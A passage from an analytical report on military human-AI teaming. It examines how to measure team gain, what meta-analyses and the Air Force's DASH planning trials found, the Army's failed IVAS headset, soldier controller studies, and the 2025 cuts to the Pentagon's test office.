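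The team does worse than the software alone because the commander corrects five of the software's 15 mistakes but also overrules it in ten of the 85 cases where it was right, leaving 85 + 5 − 10 = 80 right answers. Whenever the machine is the better member and a person can change its answers, the team's gain is the number of mistakes corrected minus the number of right answers spoiled. Better software makes a gain harder to achieve, because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the software were right 97 times out of 100, the commander could correct all three mistakes and still make the team worse by wrongly overruling it four times.

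The formula for team gain works only if each member could do the task alone. A robotic vehicle can't plan and lead a movement to contact, so there is no machine score to subtract. The army would have to compare the crew with a similar crew that has different equipment. Team gain is more useful for narrower jobs, such as identifying targets or drafting plans, where software could in principle replace the person. Where law or policy requires a person, human gain is more practical to measure, since the army can't choose the machine alone.

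### What the experiments found on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 comparisons. To combine scores as different as accuracy and writing quality, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and corrects for small samples. If the standard deviation in the commander's case were 20 points, her human gain would be about 0.5 and the team gain about −0.25.

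The real averages were close to that. The human gain was 0.64 and the team gain was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So AI usually helped people, but on average the team did worse than whichever member was better alone.

The average conceals a large split. When people were better than the AI, the team gain was 0.46, and when the AI was better, it was −0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite shows both results, with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

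| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Human gain | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Working with the AI improved people's performance more on the hotel reviews, so an evaluator who measured only that improvement would have judged the worse team more successful. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

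The team gain also depended on the type of task. It was −0.27 for decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image. The creation average came from only 34 comparisons and wasn't significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which is encouraging but far too uncertain to rely on.

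Part of the measured loss could be a statistical artefact. If two members are equally good, the team is compared with whichever one scores higher by chance. For example, if both have a true score of 80 and each measured score has a random error of about 5 points, the higher score will average almost 83, so a team with a true score of 80 will appear to lose nearly 3 points. The effect is small when one member is far better than the other, so it can't explain a result like the one for hotel reviews.

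### Feedback and newer AI

Most participants in those experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

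With such feedback the team gain averaged 0.12, and without it −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of about 0.3 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. This makes sense, because someone who sees an explanation and then the right answer can learn which kinds of explanation to believe. But only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about those studies may have caused the difference.

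Crews rarely get such feedback in the field, but an exercise can provide it after every decision. If Berger and colleagues are right, a crew that has trained with that feedback should benefit more from the same software than a crew that has only used it on operations.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore studied generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The human gain was 0.53 and the team gain was −0.35.

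The second number comes from 171 comparisons, because more than nine in ten of the full set didn't include a score for AI alone. The experiments also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The new analysis isn't fully independent of the earlier one, since the same three researchers produced both. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Still, the same pattern appeared in a set of almost entirely new experiments with more capable AI, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to the earlier software.

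Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, as the three earlier experiments suggested. This is also only a correlation. If further research confirms it, armies should focus less on how an operator approves the machine's answer and more on which parts of the job she does herself.

### The Air Force's planning trials in 2025

The most widely quoted military results come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, company and military programmers write software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The battle managers give the programmers immediate feedback.

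DASH-1, in April 2025, dealt with the early step of deciding which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply, are possible, permitted and desirable in response to something the crew has found. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario without the new software, then a similar one with it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. The software's error rate was about the same as the humans'.

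Everyone worked without the software first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, as in the command-post experiment with eye tracking. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster in two weeks. The Air Force could separate the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software.

DASH-2, in July 2025, covered the choice of weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude gave the best-known result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI was therefore 120 times faster for the whole batch and 400 times faster per plan. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes a much lower figure, "16-fold", from Colonel John Ohlund,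 who directs the trials. The two officers may have been timing different things, but outsiders can't check because the method hasn't been published.

Claude added that the AI's plans weren't all viable. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. A tired battle manager could easily miss that mistake, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target all look reasonable until someone considers the weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in the necessary checks.

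According to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software's accuracy was "on par" with that of people. One change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person spending ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check 300, more than three times as long as the staff needed to write three plans by hand. The tools ranked their solutions, so nobody has to read them all, but the quality of the top few then matters far more than the total number.

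DASH-3, in September 2025, moved on to full courses of action, including refuelling, electronic warfare and the other support an attack needs. Seven teams of programmers took part, with battle managers from the US, Canada and Britain. DVIDS reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. The organisers saw no hallucinations (plausible but invented statements), which had been a worry with language models. Weather was still only partly included, because the simulation couldn't reproduce it and people had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves.

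### Chained tools in 2026

Each 2025 trial tested one kind of decision. In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three kinds in a trial called MASH. One program proposed actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built the full plan. A different company was often responsible for each program. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the battle managers.

The published result is one captain's experience. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says that a week earlier one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could finish five or six. That is a big improvement, but the team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis of the data was "ongoing" and that early trends resembled the previous results.

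Joining tools together also lets mistakes accumulate. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error ruins the plan, 73% of plans will be sound (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The Air Force divides the work of producing an executable plan into 13 steps, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Under the same assumptions, 13 steps that are each right 97% of the time would give a sound plan 67% of the time. People who check the work between steps could therefore help more than people who approve the finished plan, especially since a bad weapon choice is easier to spot before another program has built an operation around it.

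The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes another DASH, held in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. The crews did some runs with the software and some without, and a program measured both in real time. Frost concludes that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources, but the article gives no scores, times or workload ratings. Ohlund wants future trials to use ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Those are more realistic, but they will make it harder to say what share of plans is valid.

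### Whether the trials show a team gain

The gap between 97% and 48% in DASH-3 is between the best tool and typical people. Picking the best of several tools after the test makes it look better than it is. If seven tools all had a true score of 80% and each measured score had a random error of about 5 points, the top score would average about 87%. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but an air force buying one of the other tools shouldn't expect 97%. The published accounts don't give the other tools' scores.

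The people were also at a disadvantage. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone, including the software teams, received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the participants forgot or misremembered some of the material under stress. The developers of the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their program could use. Much of the 97% may therefore reflect careful human preparation, which a staff would have to repeat whenever the orders or the enemy's weapons changed.

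Some of that disadvantage is realistic, because wars present staff with unfamiliar problems and too little time. Software that stores every missile's range is valuable for that reason. But the result comes from stressed people working on unfamiliar problems, and battle managers doing their usual work might score well above 48%.

Almost all the figures come from officers or public affairs staff of the service that ran the trials. Trade reporters drew useful caveats from the same officers, and DefenseScoop watched part of DASH-2, though the numbers it published came from Ohlund. Claude and Ohlund were candid about the faults, which makes outright exaggeration less likely, but checking the results would still require a report that gives the number of plans, the judges' criteria and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

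More importantly for Frost's prediction, no published result compares the team with the machine alone. DASH-1 and DASH-2 compared people with and without software, which measures the human gain. DASH-3's headline figures compare software with people and leave out the team. If battle managers using the best DASH-3 tool had produced valid plans 90% of the time, the human gain would have been a worthwhile 42 points, but the team gain would have been −7 points, meaning that the team did worse than the software alone.

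The meta-analyses give some reason to expect the team to do worse than the software alone, because the software was far better than the people, and teams have usually done worse in such cases. But drafting a plan is closer to creating something than to choosing between fixed options. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the software's output as an "80% solution" that gave her something to build on. A person who completes such a draft may contribute more than one who only accepts or rejects it.

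Scoring teams by the number of valid plans ready by a deadline, or by the quality of the best plan available then, would be fairer than scoring speed or quality alone. If only speed counts, the team gain will always be negative, because any human review takes longer than none. If only quality counts, a team that spends an hour polishing one plan may score well but be too slow to be useful in a battle.

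The Air Force could settle the matter easily by having judges grade the top-ranked plan from each tool, exactly as the software produced it, alongside plans from people alone and from people using the tool, without telling the judges which was which. If the trials saved the software's output, this wouldn't need another exercise. The Army could test COA-GPT the same way.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who is responsible for the Air Force's battle management programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for keeping the uses of AI narrow enough that operators still have a good intuition of what the answer should look like. This is another condition for a useful human check, and it is sensible for the same reason that people did well with birds. It also implies a limit on such checks, because people's intuition is weakest on the multi-domain problems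 where the software beat them most clearly.

### A software pilot in a crew of three

All of this treats teamwork as one person receiving advice. But the seven people in the example crew depend on each other, and a machine can do its own job well while making their jobs harder.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir, Cooke and Myers, 2018) tested a machine as a full member of a crew. Thirty teams of three flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets over five 40-minute missions. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled speed and altitude, and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by typed messages. In ten teams the pilot was a program, in ten it was another participant, and in ten it was an experimenter who knew how to coordinate the crew.

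Teams with the software pilot matched the all-human teams on the overall mission score but processed individual targets less efficiently. Teams with the experimenter did best on most measures. The pilot's job depends heavily on timing, because the navigator has to send the restrictions for the next target before the aircraft arrives, and the pilot and photographer then have to agree on an altitude that suits the camera. A good pilot notices what teammates will need and sends it, or asks early for missing information. The software could exchange messages but was poor at anticipating these needs, so its teammates had to ask for information more often.

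An army short of people might be satisfied with that result, because the program replaced one crew member in three without a measurable drop in the mission score. With only ten teams of each kind, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop. The lost efficiency would also matter more in a battle, where a crew that is late to one target may not reach the next. The program predates today's language models, which converse much more naturally, but fluency alone wouldn't fix its trouble detecting when a teammate needed something.

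*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese, Barron and Schelble, 2022) reviewed 76 empirical articles. Most of the work took place in laboratory simulations, and very little of it used serving soldiers, military equipment or long missions. The experiment with the three-member crews is typical in these respects. The Army's 2026 simulation study is unusual because it ran for two weeks with 13 soldiers, but its vehicles were simulated too.

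These gaps could bias the results in either direction. Students know less about the task than soldiers do, and teams have tended to do worse than the machine alone when the person was the weaker member, so laboratory results may understate what a skilled crew would gain. But a 40-minute mission leaves out exhaustion, boredom and the slow loss of manual skill, which would make a real crew worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

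### What to measure besides the score

The software-pilot experiment shows why a mission score isn't enough to judge a team. Two crews can get the same score while one of them is close to breaking down, and the difference may show up only in how they communicate.

A simple measure of anticipation is the number of useful messages that members send unprompted, divided by the number of requests. Suppose the drone's software sends the example crew 30 useful reports unprompted in an hour, and the crew has to ask it for ten more. The ratio is 3. If a software update leaves the mission score unchanged but cuts the ratio to 1, the crew is working harder to get the same information and will probably be the first to struggle when the pace increases. Evaluators should count only reports that somebody used, because otherwise a drone could raise its ratio by sending useless ones. They should also record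 when each message arrived, because a warning about a ditch is useless if it comes too late for the driver to stop.

Recovery needs a deliberate failure. Evaluators could freeze the left-hand vehicle without warning and time how long the crew takes to notice, how long it takes to cover the gap, and when its performance returns to normal. Including failures can even reverse the sign of the team gain. Take the commander and software again, with team gain at −5 in clear conditions. If the enemy jams the drone, suppose the software alone scores only 20, because it can't tell that its picture is corrupted, while the team scores 65. (She would still score 70 by herself, from other sources.)

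| Share of missions with jamming | Human alone | Machine alone | Team | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| 10% | 70 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 70 | 72 | 77 | +5 |

An army would conclude that the commander was a hindrance if it tested only in clear conditions, but essential if it jammed a fifth of the missions. The mix of test conditions should therefore reflect the war the army expects, and evaluators should publish the results for each condition separately so that others can recalculate the overall result for a different mix.

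Evaluators should measure each member's workload separately and report it alongside the team's score. A team that loses two points of accuracy but leaves the commander time to talk to the neighbouring unit may be the better choice. Evaluators can check whether she has spare attention by giving her a second task, such as answering radio calls, and seeing how much of it she completes.

Evaluators who log accepted and rejected advice should also record how serious each mistake was. Suppose three of the software's 15 mistakes would have led to attacks on friendly vehicles, and the commander's five corrections include two of those. She has prevented two such attacks while adding ten less serious mistakes of her own. If an attack on a friendly vehicle counts as ten times as bad as any other mistake, the weighted error total is 42 for the software alone (3 × 10 + 12) and 29 for the team (1 × 10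 + 19). By that measure, the team is the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

Serious mistakes may be too rare to appear in a short trial, so evaluators can plant some. They might include ten plans that rely on infrared weapons despite cloud cover in a set of 100, then count how many the staff reject. Suppose the staff reject eight of the ten bad plans but also 20 of the 90 good ones. A headquarters with an hour to spare can rework those 20, but one with two minutes may have no plan ready when the order is due.

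## Why soldiers and human-factors researchers should help build military AI

If an army doesn't discover until a final trial that its staff reject the AI's good plans along with the bad ones, it may have to redesign the display, rewrite the training or change who checks what. Those changes are much cheaper while the software is still being developed. *Human-Autonomy Teaming for the Tactical Edge*, the 2021 chapter that set out the Army programme's four aims, argues for starting early. Most AI research improves the machine, but an army sends crews and machines into battle together, and Schaefer, Perelman and colleagues say that how to integrate AI into military teams is largely unexplored. They call the human a "critical gap", which seems to mean that researchers know too little about how people behave with these systems, not that soldiers are the weak part. Researchers therefore have to study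 soldiers while developers are building the AI.

The argument rests on four claims, and the evidence for them varies.

Soldiers know things that written requirements leave out. For example, an engineer specifying cameras and radios for the Fort Carson robots could easily have missed that drivers would want to hear the robots. But a few days of interviews might have revealed this, so the example is better evidence for consulting soldiers than for keeping them involved for years.

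Developers can't tell how well a machine will work with people by testing it alone. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) gives the example of software that looks for improvised bombs. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that soldiers alone find 70 of 100 bombs. One model finds 80, but soldiers would have found 68 of those anyway, so the team finds 82. Another model finds only 25, all of them among the 30 that soldiers miss, so the team finds 95. A developer who tested both models without soldiers would choose the first. This calculation also assumes that soldiers act on every warning, and only a trial with soldiers can test that assumption.

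The best supported of the claims is that an AI's score alone does not predict how well a human-AI team will perform, which experiments have repeatedly shown. Lane and Rexwinkle apply this to crews. They argue that individual aptitude is not enough to characterise a team's performance and that no single expert can assess it, so they want soldiers, scientists and engineers to assess it together.

Military AI also has to keep adapting after an army fields it. The National Academies committee warns of concept drift, in which the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers changes over time. For example, a model trained to find targets in one region may do badly in another. Soldiers are often the first to notice but usually can't fix the problem themselves, which is as much a reason to keep engineers close to the unit as to bring soldiers into the laboratory.

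Finally, somebody has to answer for design choices. Suppose a developer decides that the example crew's drone won't display any shape that its software identifies with less than 60% confidence. If the crew is then killed by a hidden gun that the drone detected but didn't display, the developer's choice contributed to the deaths, although no soldier knew about it. Including soldiers in the design can reveal such choices. It can also make responsibility less clear, since the developer can later say that soldiers tried the display and didn't object. Accountability therefore requires a named official who accepts the choice, as well as soldiers who take part in the design.

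### Human-systems integration and readiness levels

Armies already have an engineering discipline, human-systems integration, for designing equipment, training and staffing around the people who will use the equipment. The US Defense Department divides it into manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and occupational health, and force protection and survivability.

The divisions matter because a single change can affect several of them. If engineers add a thermal camera to the example crew's left-hand vehicle, its operator may be unable to watch two pictures at once, which is a human factors problem. Adding a third operator would solve that but create a manpower problem, and whoever watches the camera would need training to read thermal images. A developer responsible only for the camera may not notice any of these problems.

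*Focus on the Human Element to Win the AI Arms Race*, a commentary in The National Interest, criticizes the department's 395-page design standard for focusing mostly on physical ergonomics and prescribing no method for improving mental work.

Human Readiness Levels rate, from 1 to 9, how fit a system is for human use. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published the scale as a standard in 2021 to accompany the Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers use to rate whether a technology works. Broadly, the lowest levels cover research into what users need, the middle levels cover trials of prototypes, and the highest levels cover testing and use of the finished system by its intended users.

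A system can score high on technology readiness and low on human readiness. The National Academies committee describes software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. It was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Emma Beede and colleagues studied it there in 2020 and found several causes in the clinic environment, which they discovered only by visiting. Many clinics, for example, had no room dark enough for good photographs, and the software did not grade poor ones, so improving its accuracy on good photographs would not have helped.

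A readiness level applies only to a particular version, group of users and set of conditions. If the left-hand vehicle is rated 7 in March and a software update in June changes how it chooses routes, someone has to check whether the rating still holds. The single number may also hide that infantry can use the vehicle easily while engineers can't.

### The National Academies agenda and RAND's report

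The National Academies committee that reviewed research on human-AI teams for the US Air Force found that AI developers often don't follow human-systems integration practices. Most AI came from research laboratories and civilian companies, where those practices are uncommon. Computer scientists and human-factors researchers also tend to work separately. The methods for writing military requirements are mostly designed for software that behaves the same way every time, which machine learning may not do.

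Modern software development adds another obstacle. Programmers deliver small improvements in "sprints" of a few weeks, which lets them respond quickly to users, but they may never work out what the whole system needs to do. The committee cites researchers who recommend a "sprint 0", a longer analysis of the users' work before any programming. The Air Force's DASH trials show that contact with users doesn't replace this analysis. Battle managers sat beside the programmers, but the schedule left no time for checks on weather.

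The committee wants research teams that combine computer science, human factors, systems engineering and the study of organisations. It asks developers to study the setting where people will use a system, starting before the technical tests and continuing during them. It also asks them to have users test each update before release, especially if the update changes what users see or how the system behaves. The committee also wants a repository where users can report strange behaviour, and a maintenance workforce for AI, like the one for aircraft, to look after the data, check whether a model still suits the conditions it operates in and decide when to retrain it.

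The agenda sorts its research objectives into periods of one to five, six to ten and eleven to fifteen years, so the first period ends in about 2027. The National Academies committee considered all the objectives important and said it couldn't fully rank them, which makes the list hard to use for an agency that can fund only some of them. Many of the committee's findings also rest on expert judgement rather than experiments. Besides the Thai failure, the chapter on development cites a review of successful medical software whose developers had repeatedly consulted users. Neither example includes a comparison between projects that involved users and otherwise similar projects that didn't.

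*One Team, One Fight* (2025), a RAND study sponsored by US Army Futures Command, examines the difficulties the Army may face when it pairs soldiers with AI for specific tasks, and recommends ways to overcome them. Its starting point is that cohesive units are hard to build even without machines. In the best small units, a soldier can recognise another in the dark by silhouette and walk, and the best staffs absorb their commander's style over time. According to RAND, civilian experience with AI will probably help, but the Army will have to adapt it substantially.

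That kind of familiarity takes months of working together, which a developer can't supply at delivery. Ryseff, an analyst at RAND, therefore wants the Army to put prototypes into exercises early, with safety measures such as minimum distances between robots and soldiers on foot. He also wants developers to judge a model by the skills the combined team needs. He is sceptical of AI explanations because, as he reads the experiments, they make people defer to AI without making the team more accurate. The transparency experiments found some benefit from short reasons, so the effect probably depends on the display and the task. Nobody could settle that by examining the software alone, which is a good argument for research with people.

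### The IVAS headset

The Army's best-documented attempt to involve soldiers early in developing equipment was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset rather than an autonomous system. It projected maps, thermal images and the view from a rifle's sight in front of a soldier's eyes. Microsoft developed it from 2018, and the Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it. Nextgov's *DOD IG says Army could waste nearly $22 billion on augmented reality* (2022) reports that the programme had a reputation as a procurement success because it relied on frequent user feedback and grew quickly from a $23 million prototype to a $21 billion contract.

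The feedback came partly from "soldier touch points", trials in which soldiers used successive prototypes in the field. After one early trial, conventional soldiers and marines thought the headset would be useful. Special Forces soldiers and Rangers liked a few functions, such as text translation, but thought most of the headset was no better than the equipment they already had, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

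In December 2020 the Pentagon let the Army buy up to 10,000 headsets, provided it verified fixes for the known problems before fielding the headsets. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* found about a year later that the programme still lacked an adequate plan to measure whether the latest version's problems were getting better.

In a test in May and June 2022, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its current equipment, and it did better with the current equipment. When soldiers advanced in pairs on a live-fire range, they hit fewer targets with the headset and took longer to engage them. DOT&E also reported that most of the soldiers had at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache or neck strain. Of those who felt discomfort, more than 80% had symptoms within three hours (Stars and Stripes, 2022). Three missions by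 one company is a small test, but the shooting results, the mission results and the soldiers' opinions all favored the current equipment.

In April 2022, the month before the test began, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that officials had surveyed soldiers and used the answers to change the headset, but had not set a minimum level of acceptance it had to reach, because Army policy didn't require one. The surveys contained both positive and negative views, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Without a minimum, officials could treat almost any mixture of answers as a reason to continue.

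The Army disputed this. Its spokesman told Army Times (2022) that the size of the sample, the continuity of the participants and even the weather can sway soldiers' answers. Christine Wormuth, then Army secretary, told senators that she was "pretty comfortable" with the programme's status, as Defense Daily's *Army Senior Leaders ‘Didn’t Fully Agree’ With DoD IG’s Findings On IVAS* reports. The spokesman was right that surveys are noisy, but that is a reason to fix the test conditions along with the standard. For example, the Army could have decided in 2019 that at least 70% of soldiers who had worn the headset for three nights must prefer it to their current goggles, and that they must hit at least as many targets with it. (These thresholds are invented.)

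A later version had better sensors and reliability, but the Army couldn't afford to produce it in large numbers. In April 2025 the Army stopped testing and production. A federal audit found in June 2026 that nearly 10,000 headsets would go into storage, after about $1.8 billion in spending, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*. The Army had already bought the headsets when it decided not to field them, which it said was because of soldiers' feedback and poor reliability.

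Carmen Malone, who audits acquisition for the inspector general, gave a different explanation. She told a House hearing that fast-moving requirements had led the programme to adopt "immature technologies". The two explanations are compatible, because a minimum standard would have exposed an immature display before the Army paid for 10,000 of them.

Soldiers found the faults in IVAS, and their verdict probably saved money, since the contract allowed spending of up to $21.88 billion. The case supports the claim that users know things developers need to hear. It is also strong evidence that consulting users isn't enough if the people who control the money can go ahead regardless.

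### A controller soldiers liked and one that worked better

A minimum level of acceptance would be a poor standard by itself, because soldiers don't always prefer what works best. *Warfighter Systems Integration of Robotic Combat Vehicle Controllers* (Cheng, 2025) describes an Army experiment that measured both preference and performance. Twenty soldiers, with an average age of about 24, tried eight hand controllers for a simulated robotic vehicle. They drove an obstacle course with seven of the controllers and shot at 20 stationary targets with five, then ranked the controllers for each task.

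In the shooting task, soldiers preferred controller C8 but destroyed the targets faster with C3. On the obstacle course, they finished sooner with C3 than with C4, and had fewer collisions with it than with C1 or C4.

The driving results are firmer than the shooting result. For shooting times, the slides mark some differences at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and others at a looser 9%. Five controllers make ten pairs, so at the 9% threshold about one pair would appear to differ by chance even if all five were equally good. The number of rounds fired didn't differ significantly between the controllers.

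Familiarity might explain the preference. Cheng notes that today's soldiers grew up with different video game controllers than earlier generations did, and soldiers may prefer whichever test controller feels like the one they have at home. With a month's practice, the scores and rankings might change. The targets also stood still and nobody was tired. Cheng wants later studies to be more realistic.

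Still, a programme that had asked only for opinions would have chosen C8. Officer candidates in the robot communication study likewise rated a display as more usable even though it led them to more wrong answers. Preference also matters, because soldiers may leave a disliked device in the vehicle, as the inspector general feared with IVAS. An army should therefore measure performance and preference separately and investigate when they conflict. The case against the IVAS headset was much stronger because the two measures matched.

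### Delay, small samples and old habits

Involving soldiers and researchers takes time, and a rival may use that time to field something. The Carnegie Endowment warns that once a major war begins, it may be too late to make the changes that military AI needs. An imperfect drone that is available now may be worth more than an excellent one still in trials, and Ukraine's remotely driven robots are useful even though nobody has perfected their autonomy. This objection is strongest for cheap equipment that changes every few months, because by the end of a six-month study, soldiers would no longer be using the version it tested.

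But Carnegie also says that making full use of autonomous drones would require new doctrine, organisation and training. An army can't develop those without soldiers, so skipping the trials may only move the delay to after delivery. Trials are also a small part of the wait for large programmes. These are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable version, according to the audit that Task & Purpose reported, and six months of trials would be about 4% of that. IVAS moved much faster but still didn't deliver a finished system to soldiers.

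Ryseff's proposal reduces the conflict between speed and research, because exercises take place anyway and soldiers can learn to use the prototype while researchers record what happens. He argues that waiting for AI to mature would leave American soldiers catching up under fire with opponents, such as Russia, that have more real-world experience. His approach works for a supply robot that can fail harmlessly, but a weapon that might fire on the wrong people needs more testing first, even if a rival fields one sooner.

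Small trials can also mislead. If 15 of 20 soldiers like a robot, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar soldiers who would like it runs from about 53% to 89%. And the soldiers in a trial may differ from the eventual users. In Cheng's experiment, 19 participants were enlisted infantrymen, though armoured units would also use robotic combat vehicles. In the early IVAS trial, the verdict varied with the type of unit.

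A trial with 20 people is far better for finding problems than for estimating approval. If a fault affects one soldier in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will run into it (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is 18%. Small trials therefore make sense early, when developers want to know what to fix, but a decision to buy 10,000 of a product needs a larger test with a fixed standard. Developers can also choose participants deliberately, for example by including the most experienced units and the newest recruits.

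Users may also defend the way they work now. Soldiers judge a new tool against today's tactics and equipment, and they have to learn it right away, while the benefit may come years later to somebody else. War on the Rocks describes an exercise in which many staff hadn't trained on the new data tools and didn't want to learn them during the exercise. One officer said the tool was great but he had no time to figure it out. If the developers had surveyed the staff that week, they might have concluded that nobody wanted the tool.

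The officer may still have been right about that week. A tool that people can't learn under pressure needs separate training time, and his complaint is a reason for the Army to provide it. The problem is asking for a verdict too soon. Researchers can let soldiers practise first, then compare their results with the old and new methods before asking which they prefer. Even this comparison won't reveal tactics that nobody has tried yet. To find those, researchers have to give a unit the equipment for months and let it experiment, which costs much more than a survey.

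### Machines that may need no partner

The objections above are about how to involve soldiers. A more basic objection is that human-AI teams may be temporary. When the AI was better than the person at a task, teams have tended to do worse than the AI alone. In the Air Force's DASH-3 trial, the best tool produced valid plans about twice as often as people did. If AI keeps improving, researchers may spend ten years developing displays and training to help soldiers work with software that would do better without them, and the job may no longer exist by the time they finish.

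Ryseff replies that people will remain the dominant partners because war depends on context and tacit knowledge that no data set fully captures. Software, he says, might find a battalion of vehicles in a picture but won't understand why its commander put them there. This argument is a shaky basis for a long research programme, because today's language models can at least offer plausible guesses about a commander's reasons. And even if human purposes are important in war, a person may not improve the aim of an anti-drone gun.

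A better reply is that an army can't know when to remove the soldier without measuring what the soldier adds. That requires measuring team gain both with and without jamming. The Army would therefore need this research to find out whether it had become obsolete, as some critics expect it to.

Removing the operator also leaves other people who have to work with or around the machine. A driverless vehicle still drives through ground that infantry are using, a commander still has to set its area, time limit and permitted targets, and mechanics have to work out why it stopped. These people need to predict what it will do at least as well as an operator does, and they probably get less information about it. The objection holds for narrow functions. A missile's final course corrections, for example, happen too fast for anyone to take part, and soldiers would add little to their design beyond saying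 what the missile must not hit.

### The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Trials are most useful when the people who run the programme don't also grade it. In the decisive IVAS test, DOT&E approved the test plan, observed the missions and reported the unfavourable results. In 2024, however, soldiers tried the next version at events run by the programme's own managers. DOT&E noted that these events weren't meant to reproduce operational conditions. They could help the managers improve the headset but couldn't show whether a company of soldiers would fight better with it.

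In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. In his memo, he described some of the office's functions as redundant and argued that the change would help get weapons to troops faster. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee important programmes properly.

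The services' own test organisations duplicate some of DOT&E's work, and the Army's helped to run the IVAS trials, but each answers to the service that wants the equipment. With half the staff, DOT&E can approve and observe fewer tests in the same depth, so more of the evidence will come from the services alone, as many of the published results on human-autonomy teams already do.

DOT&E continued to report after the cuts. It recorded that the Army had cancelled the last planned assessment of the IVAS headset in April 2025, the month before Hegseth's order, so the cuts didn't cause the cancellation. It also said it would cover the headset's successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, which the Army planned to develop through the same rapid prototyping route. According to Task & Purpose, Anduril, which was chosen to develop a prototype, had not yet produced one by June 2026.

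## What human involvement means when AI does much of the research

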